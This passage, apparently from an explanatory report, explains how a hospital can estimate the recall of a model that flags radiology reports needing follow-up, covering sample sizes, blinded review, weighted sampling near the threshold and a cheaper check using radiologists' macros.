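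These are minimum sizes. If true recall were 95%, a sample of 440 reports would contain at least one miss about three-quarters of the time, and the hospital could then no longer conclude that recall was above 90%. With one miss, it would need about 700 reports to reach that conclusion. A hospital that expects some misses should plan for the larger sample from the start. The reviewers shouldn't know which reports the system left unflagged, and mixing in some flagged reports is an easy way to hide this.

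If the system gives each report a score, reviewers can find more misses by reading a larger share of the reports just below the threshold. They then have to weight the results, as Normand and colleagues did, so that the borderline reports don't count for more than their share of the total.

Parkland can also check recall with less work, because some radiologists still use the macro. Staff can count how many of the reports with a macro the model also flagged. The silent run had 1,145 reports with a macro, enough to measure recall quite precisely without reading any others. This estimate would probably be too high, since a radiologist who remembers the macro is also likely to have written a clear recommendation. But a sudden drop would be a good early warning that the model had started to miss follow-ups.
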